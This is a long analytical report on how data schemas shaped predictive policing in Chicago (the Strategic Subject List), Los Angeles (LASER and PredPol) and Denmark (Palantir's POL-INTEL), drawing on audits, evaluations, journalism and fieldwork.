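|---|---|---|
| What happened in 2015 | arrest for speeding | gunshot wound in the leg |
| What the police recorded | name, date of birth, charge | name, date of birth, shooting |
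| IR number | yes | no |
| Score in 2016 | yes, probably a low one | none |

If somebody later shoots Leo, his score goes up at the next calculation, because being shot is one of the inputs, and in version 6 it was the most important one. The Chicago Police Department explained the model with the example of a man whose risk is higher because he has been "shot recently on multiple occasions". If somebody shoots Dana again, she still has no score. If the police then arrest her for speeding, which has very little to do with the danger she is in, she gets an IR number. That gets her onto the list, and the next calculation can take her wounds into account.

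A missing score is also easy to misread. From January 2019, the superintendent's morning emails to the mayor's office sometimes mentioned whether the victim or offender in the previous day's shootings had a score. Dana would not have had one, and somebody at city hall could have taken that to mean the police thought she was low-risk, when nobody had assessed her.

### How many victims this left out

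Saunders and colleagues counted 405 homicides in Chicago in the year after the first list came out, and 85 of the victims (21%) had no criminal record.

*Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) also covers victims who survived. The researchers trained their own model on Chicago police records and tested it on the 18 months from April 2018, when the police recorded 4,244 shooting victims. The model could score anyone with either an arrest or two reported victimisations in the previous 50 months, and 1,417 of the victims (33%) had neither. The department's own rule was narrower because it required an arrest within four years, so it would have missed at least a third of the victims even with up-to-date scores.

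Some of the people in that third had probably been arrested more than four years earlier. They would have had IR numbers, but the time window excluded them, and a programmer could easily have changed that window. The homicide figure is therefore a better guide to how many people had no IR number, though it covers only deaths and comes from an earlier year.

The omission also affected some groups more than others. Heller and colleagues could score 78% of the Black men who became victims, but at most half of the victims in other groups.

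### Whether the missing number was the reason

There are reasonable arguments for scoring only arrestees. Based on figures from Saunders and colleagues, people with an arrest history died in homicides at roughly ten times the rate of other residents. Heller and colleagues found that 0.9% of the people their model could score became shooting victims within 18 months, compared with 0.05% of those it left out. A department with limited staff could sensibly start with arrestees. Matching records by fingerprint also prevents mistakes that matching by name does not. In the department's general file of crime victims, 73% of records since 1999 have no date of birth, which makes it hard to tell whether two reports from a Jose Garcia concern the same man. Confusing two men could attach the wrong history to a score that prosecutors may read, which would be a serious error.

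But the 0.05% is an average across all unarrested people, most of whom have never been near a shooting. It includes people whose only report was of a stolen bicycle, so it is a poor guide to the risk for someone with a recent gunshot wound. If past shootings were the best single predictor among arrestees, they probably had some predictive value for everyone else too.

The practical obstacle was also much smaller for gunshot victims than for victims in the general file. Under the general order, the first officer at a shooting had to report the victim's name and date of birth, if known. The department had kept a separate file of shooting victims since 2011, and Heller and colleagues found that almost all of its records had names and birth dates. The file lists 13,137 victims from 2014 to 2017. Even if none of them had ever been arrested, giving each an IR number would have made the list about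 3% longer. The department must already have been matching some victim records to IR numbers, because it counted how often arrestees had been shot.

Outside researchers managed something close to this with the same records. In 2016 the University of Chicago Crime Lab began building a model for charities that work to prevent violence. It also covered people with no arrest who had reported being victims at least twice in five years, according to the lab's *Service Provision Risk Assessment* (2021). Heller and colleagues built a closely related model, using software that compares names, birth dates and addresses to estimate which records belong to the same person. Both models would still leave Dana out after her first shooting. Heller and colleagues required two reports mainly to exclude people at very low risk, but also because single victim records without a birth date are easily attached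 to the wrong person, so the missing identifier still affected their work somewhat.

Chicago's case largely meets the test for attributing a failure to a schema, because the police knew about the shootings, the missing identifier is easy to name, and a workable alternative existed. It is less clear whether the missing identifier caused the omission or was just the reason the department gave. The first model counted co-arrests, which a person with no arrests cannot have, so only arrestees could have a score. Later models added shootings and assaults as inputs but still scored only arrestees. Probably nobody decided to exclude gunshot victims who had never been arrested. The first design limited the list to arrestees, and the lack of an identifier for other people made it harder to expand.

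Someone like Dana, though missing from the ranking and the dashboard, would still appear in the department's files. The general order called for a profile of every shooting victim, covering gang affiliation, arrests and possible retaliation. A victim could also qualify for a Custom Notification without a score, for example if prosecutors had declined a case because the victim would not cooperate.

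### Other faults in the programme

The Chicago Office of Inspector General called the scores unreliable for several other reasons, most of them unrelated to the schema. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so anyone first arrested in that time had no score, and people who had stayed out of trouble kept their old one. A small percentage of people had records that showed criminal activity after their death, or more weapons incidents in four years than in the ten years that included them.

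The treatment of arrests is closer to a schema problem. The models counted an arrest the same way whether it ended in a conviction, an acquittal or a release without charge. Heller and colleagues could not have separated arrests that led to a conviction from those that did not either, because their police data did not record how cases ended. Courts decide the outcome later, so a model will treat every arrest as an offence unless someone adds court data to the police records. This mattered because a person who received a Custom Notification could face harsher charges at the next arrest, even if none of the arrests behind the score had led to a conviction. The office recommended that future models treat arrests with and without a conviction differently. It took no position on whether an arrest alone helps to predict violence.

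A single score also covered both people likely to shoot someone and people likely to be shot. Saunders and colleagues found that this caused problems in the field even with the first list, because a man in danger over gambling debts needs different treatment from a man who is a danger to others. The category was too coarse, which is an ordinary problem and was fixable. According to the Institute and the department, later versions showed the risk factors beside each name.

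Some police officers were mistaken about who was on the list. In version 5, 64,947 of the 398,684 people with a score (16.3%) were confirmed gang members. One district commander guessed that about 95% were gang members or associates, and a district intelligence officer said that everyone with a score was in a gang. The schema doesn't explain this mistake, because gang affiliation was a stored attribute that anybody could have counted. Inadequate training is a likelier cause. The only training material for commanders dated from version 3 and was out of date by version 5, and two commanders knew of no formal training. The name may also have contributed, because "Strategic Subject List" sounds like a list of suspects. Someone who believed the 95% figure would have read a speeding driver's entry as evidence of gang membership.

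Senior staff also mistakenly told the office that no outside agency had access to the scores. The Cook County Sheriff's Office had signed an agreement for access in 2015, and prosecutors sometimes received scores with a defendant's records.

### What the RAND evaluation found

The department had hired the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, to evaluate the models. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, who worked there, studied the 426 people on the first list over the following year. They could not run a randomised experiment because the department would not let chance decide who went on the list. But many people with similar scores had stayed off it, because each district had its own quota and headquarters had changed some of the names. The researchers built a comparison group from 17,754 arrestees with at least one link to a homicide victim, giving more weight to those who most resembled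 the listed people in age, race, arrests and risk score. After weighting, the group carried about as much statistical information as 273 people.

Listed people were no more or less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a homicide or a shooting. They were 39% more likely to have some recorded contact with the police, and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That last figure is based on only nine arrests, against five in the matched group, and was the only clear difference among the five outcomes tested, so its size is unreliable. The department's explanation was that detectives looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If that is right, they were using a list of people in danger of being killed to find possible shooters.

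Homicides across the city fell by about four a month when Chicago introduced the list. The researchers repeated the analysis as if the list had started in several earlier months and found drops of similar size, so the fall had begun before the list existed.

The evaluation tested the list as the police used it, and they used it little. Commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names. In 48 presentations at the department's regular performance meetings, more than two-thirds of the speakers never mentioned the list. A list backed by a proper programme of help might have done better, but its reach would still have been small, since only three of the year's 405 homicide victims were on it.

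Neither RAND nor the department evaluated versions 2 to 5. When RAND published its study of version 1, the department replied that it was already using version 5, which scored nearly 400,000 people. The Institute reported in 2015 that 29% of the top 400 people on a newer list were involved in gun violence within the next 18 months. That is a large improvement in prediction, if it held up in later use, but it does not show whether being on the list made anyone safer.

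A score might not have helped Dana much. Based on the evidence from version 1, it would have brought her more police contact and no measurable protection. To help her, the department would have needed to change both who could be on the list and what officers did with it.

### After November 2019

The department shut down the sixth model on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal grant ran out. It had no plan to fund the model afterwards, and in August it still did not have a copy of the algorithm, which the Institute held. Custom Notifications continued with referrals from other sources. The department told the inspector general that it might build similar models in future, but the city's data page lists the programme as ended and keeps the old scores only as a historical record.

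The general order for the same violence strategy had also told officers to use ShotSpotter, a network of sensors that detects gunfire and so records a place rather than a person. The city ended its use in September 2024 and had not deployed a replacement by late November 2026, Hecke (2026) reports in *Shooting victim lay undiscovered for more than 30 minutes on Thanksgiving*. In October the administration had announced that it was preparing a trial of gunshot detection and other technologies, according to Hecke (2026) in *Facing City Council grilling, Johnson administration suddenly announces gunshot detection 'pilot'*.

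The University of Chicago Crime Lab's model was one of three routes into READI Chicago, a programme that offers men at high risk up to 18 months of paid work and cognitive behavioural therapy. The other two were referrals from outreach workers and referrals from jails, prisons and parole staff. The researchers passed on only publicly available information about the men and never shared predictions with the police. Heller and colleagues report that among the men outreach workers referred, serious violence fell only for those the model also rated as high-risk, so the workers' judgement and the police data each contributed useful information. The Crime Lab warns that its model cannot score anyone who has never come into contact with the police, and it relies on outreach workers who know the neighbourhood to find those people.

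## Los Angeles: what the police databases recorded and what their auditor could not see

During the 2010s the Los Angeles Police Department used two systems to decide which people and places to watch. Operation LASER ranked people by points and marked out violent streets for extra patrols. PredPol, a commercial program, forecast where crimes would happen. Chicago's scores left out people for whom the police had no identifier. In Los Angeles, the LASER database held little about how the police had used it, and PredPol had no data on crimes that nobody reported.

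### How the points worked

LASER stands for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration. The department and a research firm, Justice & Security Strategies, designed it with federal money and first used it in the Newton area in 2011. They compared it to laser surgery, with violent offenders as the tumour. Sixteen of the department's 21 geographic areas had adopted it by the time the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General published its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019).

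In each area, analysts looked for violence and guns in arrest reports, crime reports and field interview cards, the forms officers fill in after stopping or talking to someone. They then gave points to the people they had picked out. Under the original rules, a person got five points each for being a gang member, being on parole or probation, having any earlier arrest with a handgun, and having any violent crime on their record. Each "quality police contact" in the past two years added one point. In 2017 the department changed two of these rules to give five points for every arrest for a violent crime in the past two years and five for every incident involving a gun.

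Suppose Victor is on probation and police records list him as a gang member. Officers arrested him ten years ago for a robbery with a handgun, and last year for a fist fight. In the past two years they have filled in eight cards about him, none of which mentions a gun.

| | Original rules | 2017 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 | 5 |
| On probation | 5 | 5 |
| Violence | 5 (any on record) | 5 (one recent arrest) |
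| Guns | 5 (any earlier handgun arrest) | 0 (no recent incident) |
| Police contacts | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 28 | 23 |

If Victor had been arrested three times for armed robbery in the past year, instead of once for a fight, his score under the original rules would still be 28, because violence and guns were yes-or-no questions. The 2017 rules fixed this overly coarse category, and his score under them would be 48.

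Both totals depend on definitions that the department never wrote down. Staff told the inspector general's office that a contact was "quality" if the card mentioned a gun, which would remove all eight of Victor's contact points. The guidance did not specify whether "violent crime" included minor assaults. If minor assaults were excluded, he would lose five more points. Two careful analysts could therefore give him 10 and 23 points under the same rules.

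The people with the twelve highest totals became the area's "chronic offenders" once its commander approved the list. Each area was supposed to keep at least twelve names on the list and, from 2017, another five to ten in reserve to replace anyone who went into custody. Victor's 23 points might put him near the top of the list in a quiet area and leave him off it in a violent one. If shootings in an area fell by half, it would still have twelve chronic offenders. The required number was a policy choice rather than a limit of the schema, since the department could just as easily have set a minimum score. The inspector general recommended dropping the requirement.

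### Who was on the list

When the department suspended the programme in August 2018, the database held 637 people but broke down points by category for only 255 of them. Of those 255, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had no arrest involving a gun. The *Los Angeles Times* report that Government Technology ran as *LAPD to Halt Some Data Programs After Critical Audit* applied the 44% to chronic offenders in general, but the database held only a points total for the other 382.

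Even for the 255, the figure is inexact. The inspector general's office calculated the number of arrests by dividing each person's points for violence by five. If an analyst had used the original rules, a person with six violent arrests would have received five points, the same as a person with one. The 2017 rules ignored arrests more than two years old. Some of the 44% may therefore have had more violent arrests than the office calculated.

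Another 112 people had no points, apparently because some areas did not use the system. The office visited eight areas and found that five chose people based on informal referrals, such as a patrol officer's suggestion. Three areas worked out the points for these people afterwards so that they could enter them in the database. Because the database had no field for why a person was chosen, someone who later read such an entry would see a score beside the name and naturally assume that the score had put the person on the list.

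The missing field hid the informal referrals from anyone who looked only at the data, but it didn't cause them. The auditors learned of the referrals by asking staff in person. Areas departed from the rules because the rules were vague and nobody at headquarters checked, and the office thought that some areas had compelling reasons. For example, three of the eight areas included people with only property crimes on their records, to suit local concerns.

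### What the auditor could not reconstruct

The same database served as the main evidence about the programme, and it lacked several facts that an auditor would want.

| Question | What the database held | How far the office got |
|---|---|---|
| How long was a person on the list? | a checkbox for "active", with no dates | could not tell |
| What was the person's race? | nothing | looked up the active people in other records |
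| Did the programme lead to this stop or arrest? | a written update, often without a reason | could not tell for about half of the entries |

An officer could tick, untick and re-tick the "active" box, but the database kept only the latest state. The entry for someone who had been on the list for three years would look the same as the entry for someone who had been on it for a week. In August 2018, 234 entries were active and 403 inactive, but the auditor could not work out how many of these people the department had treated as chronic offenders, or for how long.

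The gap on race was easier to fill, because other police records held the information. Of the 233 people with active entries (one had two), 53% were Latino, 31% were Black and 15% were white. Among people arrested for serious violent crimes since 2012, the shares were 49%, 34% and 12%. The list's racial makeup was roughly similar to that of these arrests, but this does not settle whether the list was fair, because the arrests may themselves be skewed.

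Almost 30% of the people in the database had no written updates. About a fifth of the 2,250 updates described attempts to check on or find someone, and in about 70% of these the officers failed to find the person. Another 34% of the updates described arrests, but officers usually did not record whether they made the arrest because of the programme or only noted it afterwards.

The department could have stored all of these missing attributes. The office recommended adding the reason for choosing each person, the dates they became active or inactive, their race, the purpose and result of each police action, and the source of each update. Officers would have had a little more to type, but this was manageable for a list of a few hundred people.

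LASER's other half was extra patrols in violent places. GPS devices in police cars counted the hours each car spent inside a target zone, which the department called "dosage". In 2018 the total was 138,498 hours, of which 51% came from empty, parked cars. The department argued that even a parked police car deters crime. But in three areas, a target zone included a police building, so cars in the station car park counted as patrols. These cars may have accounted for up to about a third of the city's total hours.

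Excluding parked cars, each zone got about 4.6 hours of police time a day. Officers spent about half an hour of that on activities they started themselves, such as stops and extra patrols. The schema included a status code for each car, which made it possible to find this out. The problem was the headline total, which combined parked cars with patrols, and the boundaries drawn on the map.

These problems made it hard to judge whether LASER reduced crime. From 2017 to 2018, violent crime fell by 5% inside the zones and by 4% elsewhere in the same areas. In six of the thirteen areas that the inspector general's office compared, the zones did no better than their surroundings. Justice & Security Strategies had reported much larger reductions in the original trial, with homicides in Newton falling from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. That is weak evidence because it covers only one year in one area,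 and because the firm helped to design the programme.

### Contacts that led to more contacts

A police contact was worth only one point, but it was the item on the scale that officers could most easily increase. For *Big Data Surveillance* (Brayne, 2017), the sociologist Sarah Brayne spent two and a half years doing fieldwork in the department, interviewing and observing 75 people. One officer told her that people got "one point for every police contact" and did not mention guns. Another gave the example of a man stopped for jaywalking one day and for failing to signal the next, which the officer counted as "two points".

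Suppose Victor has 23 points and the twelfth person on the list has 25. Officers know Victor as a reserve, so they stop him three times in a month for jaywalking, find nothing and fill in a card each time. The three cards bring him to 26 points, which puts him on the list. His photograph goes up at roll call, so more officers recognise him and they stop him more often, though his behaviour is no more dangerous than before. Brayne describes this as a feedback loop, in which the cards are both a cause and a consequence of a high score.

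The approved bulletin warned officers that being on the list did not justify a stop. This legal safeguard did little to break the loop, because officers could still stop someone for jaywalking. Searches of police databases could reinforce suspicion in a similar way. One detective told Brayne that a national system showed him how often others had looked up a name. "Just because you haven't been arrested doesn't mean you haven't been caught," he said, and he took frequent searches as a sign of guilt.

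Brayne's fieldwork shows how the loop worked, but she did not measure how many people it put on the list. The inspector general's figures suggest that the loop was weak for most people. Most of those with detailed scores had fewer than five contact points, although several had between 20 and 45. The loop probably mattered most for the few people whom officers saw every day. The department could fix the problem simply by no longer counting contacts, and its proposed revision of the programme would have stopped counting both contacts and gang membership.

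### How PredPol ranked places

PredPol used only the type, place and time of past crimes. Its designers adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks, on the theory that a burglary makes another one nearby more likely for a while. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the expected number of incidents per day in a place:

rate = μ + the sum, over all past incidents there, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the incident)

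Here μ is the place's usual rate, θ is the number of further incidents each incident tends to set off, and ω controls how quickly the effect fades. If θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1, a car theft today adds 0.03 to the daily rate now and about 0.015 a week later. The program then marked the places with the highest rates as 500-foot-square boxes, and officers visited them when they had time.

A theft adds to the sum only if the police recorded it. Ensign and colleagues conclude that PredPol was predicting where people would report or discover incidents rather than where crime would happen. These places can differ because patrols affect which crimes the police discover and some victims do not call the police.

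### When patrols produce the data

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) used drug crime in Oakland, California, to test the effect of patrols. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records and compared the results with estimates of drug use based on public health data. According to *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, a summary by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, the police records placed most drug crime in a few neighbourhoods, while the health data suggested that it was widespread. Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* reports that estimated drug use was similar across racial groups, but that police following the algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people.

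The researchers also simulated police finding additional crime in the places where the algorithm sent them, and the algorithm then recommended those places more and more. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) argues that this would happen even if the first records were perfectly representative, because the patrols would make later records unrepresentative.

In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, objected that the company did not predict drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a good reason not to treat the Oakland figures as a measure of PredPol's real effect. But some customers did use the program for drug crime. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, later found nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related offences in Piscataway,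 New Jersey. MacDonald said that the company advised against this and that police agencies made their own decisions.

Ensign and colleagues explained the loop with a simple model. It has one officer, two neighbourhoods, A and B, and an urn containing equal numbers of balls marked A and B. The balls stand for the crime records.

1. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the neighbourhood marked on it.
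2. If the officer finds a crime there, a new ball with the same mark goes into the urn.
3. The other neighbourhood gets no new ball, even if someone commits a crime there that day.
4. The next morning the officer draws from the changed urn.

If a visit to A turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11%, B would get 52.4% of patrols if they matched crime. In the model, B eventually gets all of them. Each visit to B adds slightly more balls on average, which leads to more visits to B, while crimes in A go unrecorded because nobody is there to see them. This result holds in the very long run, and with rates so close the drift would be slow. When the researchers used figures from Oakland's two busiest districts and let old records gradually expire, the model also ended up sending every patrol to the busier district, which should have had 56.7%.

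Reports from residents weaken the loop considerably, because people can call the police from a neighbourhood with no patrol. If reports and discoveries carry equal weight, and residents in both neighbourhoods report crimes at the true rates, B gets 53.6% of patrols in the model in the long run, which is off by only about one percentage point. In the researchers' simulations, the full PredPol model was less stable and seemed to remain prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

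They also proposed a correction. If officers go to one district on 90% of days, the department should discard 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other district, but keep every incident that residents report. This requires only one additional field in each record, with two possible values, to show whether an officer or a resident noticed the crime. The crime reports that The Markup later obtained from Plainfield, New Jersey, lacked this information, so nobody could have applied the correction to them.

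In Los Angeles, the feedback loop between patrols and recorded crime was probably weak. By 2019 the department used PredPol only for thefts of and from vehicles, which owners can report themselves. Officers were also unlikely to discover much crime on their visits to PredPol boxes. The inspector general's office examined 24,247 of these visits in January 2019 and found that about 74% lasted less than a minute.

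### When victims do not call

Removing arrests and drug crimes from the data does not solve the problem of unreported crime. Suppose one district has 100 burglaries a year and residents report 20% of them, while another has 60 and residents report half. The police have 20 records from the first district and 30 from the second, so even without a feedback loop, the program sends more patrols to the safer district.

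In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) studied this problem in a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia. They used a survey that asked about 10,000 residents whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. They generated artificial crimes from the survey's figures for the city's 19 urban districts, removed the unreported ones, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Predicted hotspots moved away from districts with high crime and low reporting, and towards districts with more reporting, some of which had only medium levels of crime.

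The researchers used similar models to generate and to predict the crimes, so that a poorly chosen model would not explain the result. A different schema would not have helped much either, because the police do not know about unreported crimes. They would need another source, such as a survey, but the US national survey does not publish figures for individual neighbourhoods. The schema plays a smaller part in the problem, since it stores reported incidents without any estimate of how many crimes went unreported, which makes it easy to treat the reports as a complete count.

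It is also hard to predict which neighbourhoods will lose patrols. Brayne argues that people who distrust the police are less likely to report crimes, which would reduce patrols in some poor and minority areas. But Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which assaults between Black people had the highest reporting rate of any racial pairing, and other research that found no consistent link between a neighbourhood's poverty and reporting.

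The Markup, working with Gizmodo, analysed more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 American cities and counties. In at least 84% of these places, the neighbourhoods with the most predictions had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. MacDonald replied that the software had no data on race, and that some areas had more predictions because their residents reported more crime. He may be right, but he also confirmed that the predictions followed reports. He also called the analysis erroneous and incomplete, partly because, he said, the data included test reports for departments that had stopped using the software. The Markup said it had removed predictions from outside each department's dates of use.

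More recent work has not solved this problem. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which uses data from Baltimore, still has to assume that the police database contains every crime, and lists this as a limitation. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing an area's records with those of similar areas to find places where reporting looks unusual. It warns that the difference is not an estimate of missing crime. A police chief could still use that difference to decide where to commission a survey.

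### The Plainfield test

Plainfield, a city of about 54,000 people, gave The Markup the records it needed to check the accuracy of PredPol, which had by then renamed itself Geolitica. The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) describes the method. The journalists took 23,760 predictions from February to December 2018 and removed 129 that coincided with a police visit, since an officer's presence might have prevented the crime. A prediction counted as correct if someone later reported a crime of the predicted type, in the predicted box, during the predicted shift of just under twelve hours. To be generous, the journalists made the boxes slightly larger than the company's.

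Fewer than 100 of the remaining 23,631 predictions were correct, a success rate of under 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

Even a perfect forecaster would have scored low on this measure, because the program made 80 predictions a day and Plainfield had about one crime a day of the types it predicted. If each of the 336 crimes had matched one prediction, the success rate would have been only 1.4%. The share of crimes that the program anticipated is more informative, and it was also poor, at about 10% (34 of 336).

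The result may not apply to larger cities. When the police in Elgin, Illinois, complained about the software, the company warned them that it might not work well in places with little crime. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, described by the inspector general's office, crime was almost twice as likely in the places PredPol's algorithm chose as in those human analysts chose. Patrols based on the algorithm reduced expected crime by 7.4%, about twice the reduction from the analysts' choices. PredPol's founders helped run the research, so an independent replication would have been valuable.

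The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* reports that Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police did not believe his department had used the software often, "if at all". Officials said the 129 visits were coincidences. The city had paid $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension.

Neither failing is much evidence about the schema. A program could forecast every reported burglary correctly and miss all the unreported ones, or it could have excellent data on unreported crime and forecast badly because its statistical model was poor. If officers ignore the boxes, even a badly biased forecast will not change where they patrol, so it cannot start a feedback loop. The Markup checked the predictions against police reports, so its test could not reveal crimes that were missing from both.

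The journalists ran into problems with the schema of the crime reports. Following an FBI rule, Plainfield counted only the most serious offence in an incident. If a burglar killed a householder, the record would show a murder and no burglary, so a correct prediction of burglary would look like a mistake. One of the largest categories was "offenses not covered by other classes", which combined kidnapping with public drinking, illegal dumping and alerts from gunshot sensors. The journalists had to read the descriptions of individual reports to decide which ones matched a prediction.

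### What became of the two programmes

Los Angeles police chief Michel Moore announced the end of the chronic offender programme after the 2019 audit. According to Government Technology, officers would rely more on descriptions of suspects in reported crimes and pay closer attention to people recently released from custody. Moore also promised new manuals and more central oversight. The department stopped using PredPol in April 2020, according to dates compiled by The Markup.

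Geolitica did not respond to the Plainfield findings, and it planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot sensors, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to its own patrol-management product. When The Markup asked SoundThinking about the success rate, a senior vice president replied that the company had not bought any of Geolitica's crime-prediction technology.

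## Palantir's platform in the Danish police

Chicago's risk list and the LASER database in Los Angeles each served one programme, whereas the Danish police wanted a single system in which staff could search most of what the force already had on file. They bought one from Palantir and called it POL-INTEL. It is a version of Gotham, Palantir's platform for police forces, which the Los Angeles police have also used. The Danish government promised such a platform in February 2015, days after a gunman killed two people in Copenhagen. The police described POL-INTEL as a "super weapon" before it arrived, and began using it in early 2018.

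For his doctoral thesis at the IT University of Copenhagen, *The Digital Leviathan*, Karlsson (2024) followed police data from the street into POL-INTEL and out again. He interviewed police managers, intelligence analysts and data protection officers, four people from Palantir, and eight members of the public, most of them ethnic-minority men whom the police had stopped many times. He also watched officers use the platform twice and obtained internal police documents through freedom of information requests.

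### How the platform joins records

POL-INTEL draws on eleven databases. The most important is POLSAS, a case system from the 1980s that officers still operate through menus and typed commands. The others include records of criminal convictions, police intelligence, weapons permits, vehicle owners, air passengers, suspected money laundering, and the home address of everyone living in Denmark. Staff can also add files by hand, such as a newspaper article or a photograph of a suspect.

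The platform continuously copies the relevant parts of these databases into a common store, a process the police call mirroring. Officers can still search the original databases directly. The platform treats each copied record as an object of a predefined type, such as a person, a vehicle or a case, and links the objects to one another. Palantir calls this structure of types and links the ontology. On the screen, a person appears as an icon with lines to the cars they have owned, their home, their relatives, and the cases in which they were a suspect or a witness. Clicking on an icon opens its record.

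In September 2021, officers showed Karlsson how this works in an investigation. They mapped the robberies in one area and clicked on a point to open its report. From there they moved to a suspect and then to his vehicles, which they could compare with the cars mentioned in the robbery reports. The imaginary town with four tables had no vehicle numbers, so its analyst could not have made that comparison.

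Chicago's list left out shooting victims who had never been arrested. Denmark also largely avoids this problem, because every resident has a personal identification number, arrested or not. A senior intelligence analyst told Karlsson, with some exaggeration, that the Danish police know where 99% of people live, while nobody knows where anyone in Berlin lives.

Most users see only part of the platform. Roughly 10,000 have a version called Finder, which works like a web search. About 1,200, mainly intelligence analysts and managers, have Analyse, which adds maps, charts and network diagrams. (Elsewhere in the thesis, Karlsson puts the number of Analyse users at about 650.) A patrol officer with Finder can look up a name or an address, but one who suspects that several thefts are connected has to persuade someone with Analyse to draw the network and check.

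### Following a stolen machine

An analyst in one police district described to Karlsson how officers record the theft of a large machine, such as an excavator without a number plate, from a building site. The officer who takes the report has to give the theft a five-digit crime code, and at least three are plausible: theft from a building site, stolen vehicle or unregistered vehicle. The analyst cannot predict which code a given officer will choose.

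| Step | What the police now have | What can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| The officer fills in the POLSAS form | time, place, people involved, free text | anything the officer does not write down |
| The officer picks a crime code | one of three plausible codes | the fact that the other two also fit |
| POL-INTEL copies the report | a case object with links | probably a link to the excavator, which has no plate to match against the vehicle register |
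| A map displays recent crimes | a pin, if the map includes that code | the free text, or the whole theft if the map leaves out the code |
| An analyst looks for similar thefts | a list of cases under the chosen codes | thefts under any code the analyst did not think of |

To get around this, the analyst searches for all three codes in the same area over the past six months. The search might return five hundred incidents, which the analyst reads through to find the ones that are actually alike. The police can find the earlier thefts this way, but only if somebody knows that the codes overlap and has time to read the results. A newcomer who searched only for stolen vehicles would get a shorter list, with no sign that cases were missing.

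Most of this loss happens before Palantir's software is involved. The crime codes come from Danish law and from POLSAS, so another company's platform would have copied the same inconsistent records. Adding a code for building machinery might help with excavators, but Karlsson points out that finer crime categories give officers more chances to choose the wrong one. Bowker and Star found the same trade-off in death certificates.

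The map in the fourth step is SmartSpot, which the dispatch centre uses to plan patrols. It shows pins for burglary, assault, arson, unrest and similar offences, but not for tax evasion or environmental crime. In Karlsson's view, this selection directs police attention towards offences of the poor and reflects what the police exist to protect. A simpler explanation is that a patrol car can do little about tax evasion. The selection also applies only to this map, since POL-INTEL itself includes the register of suspected money laundering. It would matter more if senior officers used the same map to judge how much crime a district has.

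### A pepper spray on a small screen

A man whom Karlsson calls Nicholas was going to a nightclub with friends and offered to put their coats in his car. When the police searched him outside, they found pepper spray on a pink keychain in the pocket of a woman's jacket in size extra small. Nicholas is two metres tall, but the police charged him with possessing an illegal weapon.

He says that for the next six months, a patrol car that stopped him would wait for a second one, and officers would approach with their hands on their weapons. He attributes this change to the small screen in the police car, which he says shows only a few words, such as "suspicion of firearms". An officer reading that would have good reason to be careful, but would not know about the pink keychain.

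This is his account, and Karlsson does not have one from the officers who stopped him. If it is right, three things contributed. The first officers charged the wrong person, an error of judgement that any database would have preserved. The weapon category was too broad to distinguish pepper spray from a pistol. The screen also left out the details, although the arresting officer could have typed them into the free text. The screen would have been the easiest of the three to change, since it only needed to show the words "pepper spray".

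Dispatchers work under similar pressure. When they send a patrol to an address, the officers ask who lives there and what those people are known for. The head of one dispatch centre said that his staff run a quick search in Finder and pass on the answer, such as that a family of five is "not known for anything special". Another call comes three seconds later, so nobody has time to find out what an entry was about, and the number of entries can become information in itself. A senior analyst explained that an officer might look at a man whom the police have stopped 25 times without ever charging him and conclude that nobody gets stopped that often for no reason.

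A human rights lawyer described a client with no criminal record whom officers stopped because, they said, the computer held a lot of information about him. Some of that information was his complaints about earlier stops. The lawyer thought the officers might be punishing him for complaining, or the system might not make clear what kind of entries they were reading. Only the second would be a fault in the schema or the screen, and an overseer could test it by checking what an officer sees when searching the man's name.

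### Palantir's case for its ontology

A senior Palantir engineer told Karlsson that the company begins by asking a new customer, "we want to describe your world, how do you see your world?" A bank might answer with accounts, transactions and customers, and a police force with crimes. On this account, the customer then defines what counts as a person, a case or an arrest, and Palantir supplies the means of storing those categories.

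Palantir makes a similar case in its publications, which Karlsson quotes. It writes that its ontology joins scattered pools of data and presents them "in the language of the enterprise". In one article, the ontology's product lead and co-authors explain that they modelled it on the detective's pinboard because people find software easier to reason about when it resembles something they already know. The head of Palantir Scandinavia added that the platform should make sense to people with no training in data or computer science.

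Before POL-INTEL, an officer who wanted to know whether a suspect owned a car and had a weapons permit had to open separate systems, each with its own layout. March and Simon argued that information travels more easily when it fits a shared vocabulary, which is a good argument for bringing these systems together. But a pinboard is good for finding out who knows whom, and less obviously useful for finding out what five hundred thefts from building sites have in common.

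Suchman tested any scheme of categories by asking who defines it and whom it sorts. In Denmark, "the customer" meant police managers, who worked out the categories with Palantir's engineers. People like Nicholas had no say. Parliament had to pass a law before the police could use the platform, but no member asked to speak at the bill's second reading in May 2017. In 2021 a member of parliament told Karlsson that only about three people were left who might know something about POL-INTEL.

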